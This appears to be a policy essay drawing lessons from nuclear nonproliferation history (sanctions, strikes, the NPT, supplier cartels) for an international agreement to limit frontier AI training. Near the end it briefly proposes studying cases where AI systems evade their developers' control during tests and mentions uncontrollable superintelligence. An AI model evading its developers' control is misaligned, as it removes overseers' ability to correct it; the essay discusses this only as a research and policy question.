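India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel for an Indian power station. India built more of its own technology. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for another test, and the United States persuaded India to call it off. India hid its preparations better in 1998 and tested five devices that May.

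The United States imposed sanctions on India immediately after its 1998 nuclear tests, but had lifted nearly all of them by late 2001. In 2005 it offered India civilian nuclear trade, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against supplying countries that don't accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, but kept its weapons and didn't allow inspections of its military plants. India had a huge market, and the United States wanted a partner against China. The exemption improved relations with India, but it also showed other countries that a large enough holdout might eventually get the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without joining it.

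In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. It hesitated, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul in reply, and negotiated a freeze instead. North Korea shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant under inspection, and the United States and its allies promised two reactors less suited to making bomb material and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The freeze lasted about eight years. The new reactors fell far behind schedule, and in 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. The agreement collapsed, North Korea left the NPT, and in 2006 it tested its first bomb.

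The UN has sanctioned North Korea since then without reversing its programme. North Korea trades mostly with China, which dislikes the weapons but fears the collapse of North Korea's government more. The United States had little trade left to cut off. By contrast, the inducement kept the plutonium plant idle during the freeze, as inspectors could see.

### Why imposed sanctions make the policy look worse than it is

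Pakistan, India and North Korea all built bombs despite sanctions, but Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that these are the wrong countries to look at when judging whether sanctions work. He analysed countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, collected cases in which the United States had imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail.

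Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made such sanctions much more likely. The sanctions did not stop programmes that were already under way. Countries that relied heavily on the United States for trade or protection were less likely to start a programme. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

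Governments that expect to give way under sanctions mostly never start a weapons programme, so counting only the sanctions imposed understates how well the policy works. Suppose 20 governments would like a bomb. Sixteen rely on the United States and drop the idea when they learn what they would lose. The other four go ahead, Washington sanctions all of them, and one stops. The imposed sanctions have a success rate of 25%, but the policy has prevented or ended 17 of the 20 programmes. South Korea and Taiwan are useful exceptions because they did start programmes, before the threat was credible, and learned of it later.

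Miller's statistics may not fully exclude a rival explanation. A country that relies on the United States for protection has more to lose from sanctions, but it also has less need for a bomb of its own. Either could produce the same pattern, and the South Korean documents suggest that both mattered. Other conditions changed in the same years too, as more countries joined the NPT and exporters became more reluctant to sell reprocessing plants. Still, reviewers in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book largely accepted his case, and one, Julia MacDonald, called his emphasis on sanctions convincing.

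### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, after trying diplomacy and sabotage, Israel sent aircraft to destroy Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Using Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Saddam Hussein's government had been drifting towards a full nuclear weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack led it to begin one in secret.

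The attack also made the work harder. Iraq gave up on plutonium from a foreign reactor and tried to enrich uranium itself, which was slower. The programme was badly managed, but by Braut-Hegghammer's account, ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb. It then lost the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the bombing began. Inspectors who arrived afterwards found more than 20, and destroyed much that the bombers had missed.

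Israel attacked again in September 2007, destroying a reactor that Syria was secretly building in the desert with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site and put up another building. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the original had very likely been a reactor. Syria is not known to have tried again, and civil war broke out there in 2011. It had relied on foreign help to build a single reactor. Israel did not publicly claim the attack, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate.

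Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a longer list of attacks, including wartime raids, in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). They concluded that attacks can delay a programme, but doubted that the circumstances behind past successes would apply to Iran. Their finding is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's, since an attack can delay a bomb and also make a government want it more.

In an example with invented numbers, a government has a 30% chance of deciding to build a nuclear weapon, which would take it five years. Bombing its reactor raises that chance to 80% but extends the work to 12 years. The attack therefore cuts the chance that the government has a weapon from 30% to zero between years 5 and 12, but raises it from 30% to 80% after that. An attacker who expects the government to fall or change its mind within a decade might accept this trade-off. One who needs the programme to end permanently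 would have to attack again, inspect, or make peace.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67% and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons.

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the attacks began and then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to the text of a November 2026 IAEA report that the Iranian outlet Tabnak published. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

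The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which set back its ability to enrich more uranium. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, but they now can't say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is, or in what condition, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in an interview quoted in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

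Diplomacy briefly restored some of the inspectors' access. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, and inspectors returned to several undamaged sites. Later that month the UN reimposed sanctions. Britain, France and Germany had started that process in August because Iran had not resumed full cooperation or entered direct talks with Washington. Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement and formally ended it in November. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again. The most intense fighting wound down in April, but no negotiations on limiting the programme have followed.

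In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In his next report, on 13 November, Grossi said that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. This does not prove that Iran is building a bomb. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year. They had planned to inspect it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The agency says it doesn't know the plant's exact location (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, 2026).

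Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear sites. In November, Iran, Russia and China said at the IAEA that full inspections would require an end to attacks and credible guarantees against new ones. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no country may suspend its inspection duties on its own. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports both statements. The state outlet Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) reports that calls inside Iran to reconsider NPT membership have grown and now include some from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader.

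Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Whether or not that is true, both wars followed IAEA findings, and a government in Iran's position would have some reason to think that inspections help its enemies choose targets. The United States has offered \$20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which may get it a little of what inspectors used to learn routinely.

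### When each means worked

Advice alone stopped none of these eight programmes once the leader had committed himself. The eight are a hard test of advice, because governments that took it early rarely became famous cases. Sweden, for example, investigated nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s and dropped the idea after a long domestic debate. Advice seems most likely to work before a programme has a budget and a president's personal backing.

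Rewards worked while both sides kept their promises. North Korea's plutonium plant stayed shut for about eight years, and Libya gave up its equipment. But a reward can be easier to take back than a weapons programme is to rebuild. A writer in the ISSF roundtable cites Trump's departure from the Iran deal as an example of how tempting it is for a president to abandon the other political party's commitments. A government that saw what happened to Iran and Libya will probably want its reward early, or in a form that nobody can take back.

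Pressure worked best on governments that depended on the United States for their survival. It also required cooperation from other suppliers, a specific demand, and a US government that cared more about stopping the bomb than about anything else it wanted from the country. South Korea met all of these conditions, and the Americans also gave President Park a reason to feel safer. Pakistan met almost none of them. The demand also had to come early. South Korea had no plutonium when it gave way, and Taiwan still had not separated any in 1988.

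Force delayed programmes that relied on one or two hard-to-replace buildings. It was less effective against a country with many scientists, material it could move, and several technical routes to a bomb. In Iraq, defeat in war and years of on-site inspection produced the lasting result.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Many of the countries that might build frontier AI, other than the United States and China, depend on American protection. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and much of Europe rely on American military power, as do the Gulf states, which also rely on American chips. The nuclear record suggests that most of these countries would stay out of frontier training if Washington wanted them to. Washington has already had some success with a smaller demand. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations before Microsoft invested \$1.5 billion in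 it in 2024. However, G42 only had to change suppliers and could keep building AI.

The United States could press South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons program while keeping thousands of its own warheads. An AI restriction of the kind MIRI wants would require the United States to stop its own development too. It has not agreed to that, and China does not depend on any country the way South Korea depended on the United States. None of the eight cases shows how to make a superpower give up a technology it thinks it needs.

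A protector would also find it harder to reassure an ally about AI. Washington could tell Park that American forces would answer a North Korean attack, and then send the bombers. The closest equivalent for AI might be a promise to share the protector's best models and defend the ally's computer networks. That could satisfy a country worried about cyberattacks or economic decline, but no ally can protect a country from a superintelligence that its makers can't control.

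Time is a more serious problem. Park suspended his project about two years after the first high-level American report on it, and the Americans thought he needed until at least 1980 to build a bomb. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly restarts AI development after a two-year pause catches up in less than six months. A two-year diplomatic campaign would be far too slow to stop it. A country with 1% of the leader's compute would need more than two and a half years to catch up, so a campaign as fast as the one in South Korea might finish in time.

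Miller's finding suggests a way around the shortage of time, because a threat known in advance can work before a project starts. Congress made its threat against states seeking nuclear weapons credible by writing it into law. The trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose for uncertified countries would do something similar. But the United States set its own law aside when it needed Pakistan's help, and it could do the same for a country whose ports or oil it needed.

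Taiwan's reactor was no more secret than a large data centre would be. The Americans were worried about an unmonitored exit from the fuel pond and about secret research, and they learned of these from inspectors and a spy. AI inspectors would need similar access to learn what the chips were being used for. Iran's experience suggests that a country won't grant this access if it expects the findings to be used to choose targets for attack. A treaty that provides for both inspections and attacks, as MIRI's draft does, would therefore probably need a firm promise not to attack a site that passes inspection.

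Most countries would find it harder to recover from the bombing of a data centre than Iraq did from the bombing of Osirak. Iraq could build its own enrichment equipment, though badly and slowly, but very few countries could replace a destroyed stock of advanced chips if suppliers refused to sell them more. However, a strike after the training run would leave the model intact if someone had kept a copy elsewhere. Iran had to hide 440.9 kilograms of uranium in physical containers, while a finished model is a file that could fit on a portable drive.

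AI is probably the harder case overall because of its civilian value. Kissinger's staff could tell him that South Korea would not need reprocessing for several years, and Park could give up the plant and keep his power stations. Even so, Habib and Lord recorded that the State Department's science bureau doubted how far the United States could legitimately press an NPT member to cancel a small plant that might be peaceful. A frontier model would be worth far more to a country than that plant was. The nearest equivalent to the South Korean bargain is the supplier club's offer of chips for ordinary use but not for large training runs. The value of that offer depends on how much better the forbidden models would be.

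Some evidence on these questions could emerge before any treaty. The most direct would be a dependent government giving up a large training run because its protector asked. Internal documents, if they became available, would show, as the CIA's 1978 study did for Park's project, whether the government feared losing chips or protection, or had run out of money. If several exporters announced automatic penalties on a fixed date, researchers could repeat Miller's analysis and check whether countries that rely on those exporters started fewer frontier projects afterwards than similar countries that don't. They would need to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of protection, perhaps by comparing countries that buy American chips but have no American defence commitment with allies that have both. Governments could also start measuring now how many months pass between the first suspicion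 of a smuggled chip shipment and a foreign government's decision to stop it.

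## Did treaties with missing members still reduce the danger?

Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than people feared before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On 21 March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In a later answer he went as high as 25 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, with about 12,187 warheads among them (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

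Kennedy's forecast of 25 may have been too high even without the treaty, so the difference between 25 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed decades of forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts and found that most were too pessimistic. A forecaster who counts the countries able to build a bomb will guess too high if most of them don't want one.

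CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) credits treaties with holding countries back from nuclear weapons, but it also credits American promises to defend allies and tough penalties for governments caught seeking the bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in the ISSF roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book, reads the book as implying that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers without American nonproliferation policy. The treaty, the alliances and the sanctions all developed over the same decades, so we can't separate their effects by counting nuclear powers.

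The NPT also lacked important members for a long time. France and China, two of the five nuclear powers it recognises, stayed out until 1992. South Africa joined in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty still became almost universal, though India, Pakistan and Israel built their arsenals outside it.

### Treaties that ask for little

Governments comply with most of the treaties they join. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this may be because states mostly join treaties that require what they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs larger penalties. A good record of compliance with shallow treaties is therefore poor evidence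 that states would comply with a deep one.

It would be easy to write an AI treaty that every country obeyed but that changed nothing. For example, governments could forbid training runs above $10^{30}$ FLOP, but a run that large would take the Colossus 2 data centre described earlier about 70 years at 40% efficiency. MIRI's ceiling is a million times lower, so it would require countries to change much more.

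A treaty also requires more change from some members than from others. MIRI's proposed ceiling on AI training would require almost nothing of a country with no large data centres, but the United States would have to stop an industry. If 150 governments signed such an agreement, most of the signatories would probably be countries that had no plans to train frontier AI. The number of members would then be a poor measure of how much training the treaty had prevented.

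Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took a more hopeful view in *On Compliance* (1993). They thought states generally intend to keep their promises, and traced most non-compliance to vague treaty language, lack of capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. They recommended clearer rules, better information and practical help, and gave sanctions a small role. They also thought a treaty could survive some non-compliance, and that the acceptable amount depended on the treaty.

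Parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had to submit new plans for cutting emissions by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Some small ministries may have lacked the staff, but richer governments could have met the deadline and probably had political reasons for waiting.

Both accounts could describe the same AI agreement. One government might fail to report a forbidden training run because nobody had told it whether further training of an old model counts, while another might understand the rule and break it to win a race. Deliberate cheating becomes more attractive as an agreement gets deeper, so the remedies of Chayes and Chayes probably matter most for countries far from the frontier.

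### Estimating the NPT's effect

Researchers can't assign countries to the NPT at random, and countries that choose to join may differ from those that don't, so it is hard to isolate the treaty's effect on whether countries seek nuclear weapons. Suppose that 90 countries have little interest in a bomb and each has a 1% chance a year of starting a programme, while ten countries with dangerous neighbours each have a 7% chance. If the 90 join and the ten stay out, members will on average start programmes at one-seventh the rate of non-members, even if the treaty has no effect.

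*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why it is hard to tell from the data whether the treaty stopped countries from building nuclear weapons. Some governments joined because they never wanted the weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure from allies, and were then hindered by inspections. In other countries, a new leader wanted a bomb but had inherited the treaty, and could not expel the inspectors without revealing his plans. All of these governments have a reason to claim they never wanted a bomb, which makes them hard to tell apart.

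In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this. Each observation in their data is one country in one year. They estimated how likely a country was to ratify the NPT, as a guide to what it wanted, and then matched observations that were similar except that one country had joined and the other had not. Among these matched cases, the estimated chance of seeking nuclear weapons was 6.65% a year for countries outside the treaty and 1.14% for members.

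Those percentages apply to a state with enemies and the industrial capacity to build a bomb, and are much too high for an average country. If they stayed constant, about half of such states outside the treaty would start a programme within ten years, compared with 11% of those inside it, which is a large effect for a treaty with no penalties of its own.

The estimate is still uncertain. Governments hide their nuclear programmes, so historians disagree about when some of them began and ended. With so few cases, changing a handful of dates can change a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Their own matching can't account for a desire for nuclear weapons that a government kept completely secret. CSIS notes that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse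 the finding, though a smaller one could still make the treaty look more effective than it is.

Comparing members with outsiders also misses any effect the treaty had on both. After India's 1974 test, the main suppliers of nuclear equipment agreed on export controls that made it harder for countries to build a bomb, including those outside the treaty. If the treaty helped bring about those controls, the comparison understates its total effect. The NPT probably prevented some weapons programmes, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

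Some evidence suggests that an effective treaty attracts members. Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) uses membership data and archives on Australia and Switzerland to argue that states were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons without assurance that others would comply, and joined more readily when the regime seemed to work. Players in the earlier stag hunt would behave the same way. This suggests that weakening an AI agreement to get more signatures could backfire.

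### When rivals stop other countries together

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the NPT as great powers working together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union competed almost everywhere, but both gained from keeping the number of nuclear powers small. If they worked together, a country under pressure from one could not easily turn to the other for protection.

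Cooperation of this kind took more than twenty years to achieve. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an analysis which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested bombs in the meantime. An agreement on AI may come too late if the United States and China must first become equally vulnerable and if, as some people think, a single superintelligence would be fatal.

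Great powers also stop cooperating when they want something else more, as the United States did when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A violator's other memberships may protect it too. The chapter *Enforcement* in Kaplow's book finds that states which belonged to more of the nuclear regime's agreements were less likely to face costly punishment for breaking its rules. A government could have reason to think such a violator was more likely to start complying again. But similar leniency under an AI agreement would let a country gain some protection by signing every minor declaration.

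At the latest NPT Review Conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft outcome document but could agree on little else, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Late in the talks, the draft also lost two paragraphs, one of them about North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

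The conference ended on 22 May without a consensus document, the third failure in a row. An important reason was the draft's statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward and called the failure "disastrous for this regime".

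He may be right, but similar conferences also failed to agree on a final document in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and no wave of departures followed. The treaty still has 191 parties, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that their legal obligations remain, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). If Iran left the treaty and built a bomb before the next conference in 2031, that would be much stronger evidence that the NPT is weakening than another failure to agree on a document.

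### A party without inspectors, and a late arrival

A country inside a treaty can be more dangerous than one outside it. The Soviet Union was a founding party to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the laboratory. They could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

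A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that wants a forbidden weapon and doesn't expect inspectors has little reason to leave, and membership makes it look less suspicious than a non-member with the same laboratories.

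Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. That August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia, Syria's protector, that Syria would join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. International inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by mid-2014.

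The attacks continued after Syria joined the treaty. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, in an attack that killed more than 80 people. OPCW investigators also blamed the government for several chlorine attacks. Syria's declaration had been incomplete, and inspectors needed the government's cooperation to look for the items it was hiding.

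The result was still much better than leaving the whole arsenal in place during a civil war. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals made some very large attacks impossible, and inspectors gained a declaration to check. The damage from chemical weapons is roughly proportional to the amount used, so removing most of an arsenal removes most of the danger. The same success rate with data centres would be far less reassuring if a single undeclared one could cause the whole disaster.

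### Why countries joined the ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members may not trade those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, or import from them some products that contain the chemicals. The ban does not apply to an outside country that shows it complies with the rules. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes, and the protocol gave them extra time to switch. Every UN member eventually ratified the protocol.

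The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had no such trade restrictions. It limited the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries but not those of China or India. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and lost no trade as a result. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. A party that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving or by refusing a new target. Global emissions kept rising after the protocol was adopted.

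Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's membership to its trade restrictions. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy and sell, so joining became more attractive. The threat of a trade ban worked so well that members hardly had to impose one. The threat was also believable, because a ban protected member countries' industries.

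But the ozone problem was easier in other ways. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop and sell substitutes instead. American officials estimated in 1988 that controls would benefit the United States much more than they cost, even if it acted alone. Giving up fossil fuels was a much larger sacrifice, and a trade ban strong enough to force it might have cost Kyoto's members more than they were willing to pay.

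Some AI restrictions, such as mandatory testing, resemble the ozone case. Supplier states could refuse to sell chips to nonmembers that don't test their models, and testing may add little to the cost of developing a model. A halt to frontier AI is closer to Kyoto, because no substitute offers a government everything it hopes to gain from superintelligence. The trade bans proposed by Trager and colleagues would still make staying out less attractive, but they would need to be much more severe to support a halt than a testing rule.

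Scientists could also detect violations of the ozone treaty by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had unexpectedly risen, and they later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A secret training run releases no chemical that spreads around the world, so the parties to an AI agreement would need other ways to detect it.

### Leaving when a neighbour is dangerous

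In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision one day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Finke reports that it cited American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency as its reasons. North Korea tested a bomb three years later, despite the dispute over whether it had left legally.

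North Korea is the only country to have left the NPT, perhaps because a public exit alerts everyone who might stop a weapons programme. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. That record is encouraging about inspections, but a government close to building a weapon can leave the treaty first.

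The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines did much good even though the biggest military powers, the United States, Russia, China and India, never joined. More than 160 other states did, and they have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Those mines can no longer kill civilians, regardless of what countries outside the treaty do.

In 2025 the treaty started losing members near Russia, which had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal in June, and Finland and Poland followed that summer. All five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine could not do the same because, under the treaty, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

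For nearly three decades, most members of the Mine Ban Treaty could tolerate Russia's absence. Finland, which borders Russia, joined only in 2012 and left when Russia seemed more dangerous. So a state that stays out of a treaty may do little harm at first and then cause several members to leave within months. Countries far from Russia stayed in, but distance would offer less reassurance under an AI restriction, because an AI system can reach computers in any country connected to the internet.

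### How an AI agreement might end

Few proposals for limiting AI explain how the limits would end. In a July 2026 workshop paper, Finke compares eight treaties or treaty systems, including the NPT and the ozone agreements, and finds that none specifies the conditions for ending it once its purpose is achieved. They mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave early.

In his example, the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute, while some less capable countries stay out. The cap would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two more years or end it. A party could withdraw with four months' notice under extraordinary circumstances.

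Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on how fast an outsider might catch up. He imagines a country that was well behind buying enough chips for a training run at the cap and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction so far took around four months, so a longer notice period might prevent a member from withdrawing in time to stay ahead. Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

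MIRI's draft has much stricter exit terms than Finke's, which suits an agreement meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence. Finke's terms suit members who would restart their own projects to avoid falling behind. His version could make governments more willing to sign, but one ambitious outsider could then give every member a legal reason to resume. Still, an open withdrawal gives the other members some warning, unlike a secret violation.

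The fixed term creates another problem, which Finke acknowledges. Developers who expected the cap to end could spend the five years preparing. They could also keep buying chips, as in Gan's model. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the world's AI compute would grow about 390-fold by the end of the term. The end of the agreement could then set off a much faster race than the one it interrupted. Raising the cap in stages, as Finke prefers, would help only if the parties agreed on the stages before the deadline, and a limit on chips would help more.

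### One more nuclear power and one superintelligence

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists several common objections to the comparison: AI is useful throughout the economy, it is hard to detect, private companies develop it, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to assume that the NPT's reassuring record would carry over to AI.

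The world has survived Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea getting nuclear weapons. A government that has them usually wants to survive, and it can choose not to use them. The builders of a superintelligence beyond human control would have no such choice. If MIRI's staff are right that one superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, an AI treaty could limit the spread of superintelligence as well as the NPT has limited the spread of nuclear weapons and still fail to prevent human extinction.

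Suppose that 20 states could build the forbidden technology, and that an agreement made each of them less likely to try by as much as Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated for the NPT. The annual chance would fall from 6.65% to 1.14%. Over ten years, the expected number of states that tried would fall from about ten to about two. But if the states decided independently, the chance that at least one of them tried would fall only from near certainty to

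$$1 - (1-0.0114)^{200} \approx 90\%.$$

Some attempts might fail, and most of the 20 would lack the chips to finish quickly. But if one success would kill everyone, an agreement must be far more reliable than the NPT has been, or include some way to stop the last two states.

But many of AI's dangers grow with the number of developers. Each additional developer might let thieves steal its model, sell the model to criminals, or release it without enough testing. Reducing the number of developers from ten to two would prevent most of that harm, even if the last two never joined the treaty. Even the risk of losing control of AI may grow this way if it comes mostly from separate mistakes, as in the earlier example of five states.

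Nuclear danger grows with the number of nuclear powers, but a single pair can be enough to cause a nuclear war. Nine nuclear powers form 36 pairs that might fight each other, while the 25 that Kennedy feared would have formed 300. Most of those pairs would have had no quarrel, but keeping the number down probably prevented some very dangerous crises. According to Finke, Kennedy is quoted as putting the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. If he was right, the world has survived having a few extra nuclear powers partly by luck.

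Part of this disagreement can be tested. Researchers could collect cases in which AI systems evade their developers' control during tests, then check whether the same failure appears in models that other companies trained differently. Failures with separate causes that careful companies could fix would support the reply, while a shared failure that no company could fix would support MIRI. The tests would cover today's models, so they could only suggest how a superintelligence would behave.

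It will also be hard to tell whether an AI agreement changes anything unless governments prepare before they negotiate one. They could ask companies to register their planned training runs confidentially with an auditor, including the size, date and location of each. After an agreement took effect, the auditor could count how many runs companies had cancelled in member countries and how many they had moved abroad. Researchers studying the NPT have no such list of the bombs governments were planning to build before they joined. A comparison of member countries with similar ones that stayed out would still have the selection problem, but it might be less severe if some governments joined late for accidental reasons, such as an election that delayed a vote in parliament.

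## Can outsiders be denied chips and caught building in secret?

Suppliers of nuclear technology have been trying for half a century to keep it from governments that want a bomb. They organised after India used a Canadian reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. Seven exporters (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada) began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A committee of exporters already existed, but it was for parties to the NPT, which France had not joined.

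The exporters also worried about one another. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, while France was selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. A country that insisted on strict terms by itself could expect to lose contracts to one that didn't. In 1978 the group published common rules under which members would sell listed items only to buyers who accepted inspection of them, and would be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to anyone.

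The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are promises between governments, and no court enforces them. The group has also tended to adopt them late. It added ordinary industrial equipment to its lists only in 1992, after inspectors in Iraq had found how much of it the country's weapons programme had bought. It also began to require that buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, a rule it later waived for India.

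### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. From the late 1980s his suppliers also served other governments. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf. Libya ordered a whole enrichment plant and got drawings of a bomb. Iraq turned down an offer in 1990. The network used firms and workshops in Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, and some of those countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

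Khan confessed on television in February 2004, after Libya had given up its programme and told investigators where the equipment came from. Musharraf pardoned him, and he spent about five years under house arrest. Few of his associates served long prison sentences.

Iran first bought from his network in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006, and Libya, another customer, never enriched any. Running the equipment was evidently much harder than buying it, which gave other governments time to discover the programs. But the network operated for more than fifteen years before anyone shut it down, and Iran kept what it had learned.

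### When suppliers compete

Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that nuclear technology spreads more easily when more suppliers compete to sell it, because buyers can play them off against each other. Great powers try to close the market, and in her account they do so best when one of them dominates, less well when there are two, and worst when there are several. Intense rivalry between them also makes it harder. China, for example, helped Pakistan with its bomb program while the United States was trying to stop it.

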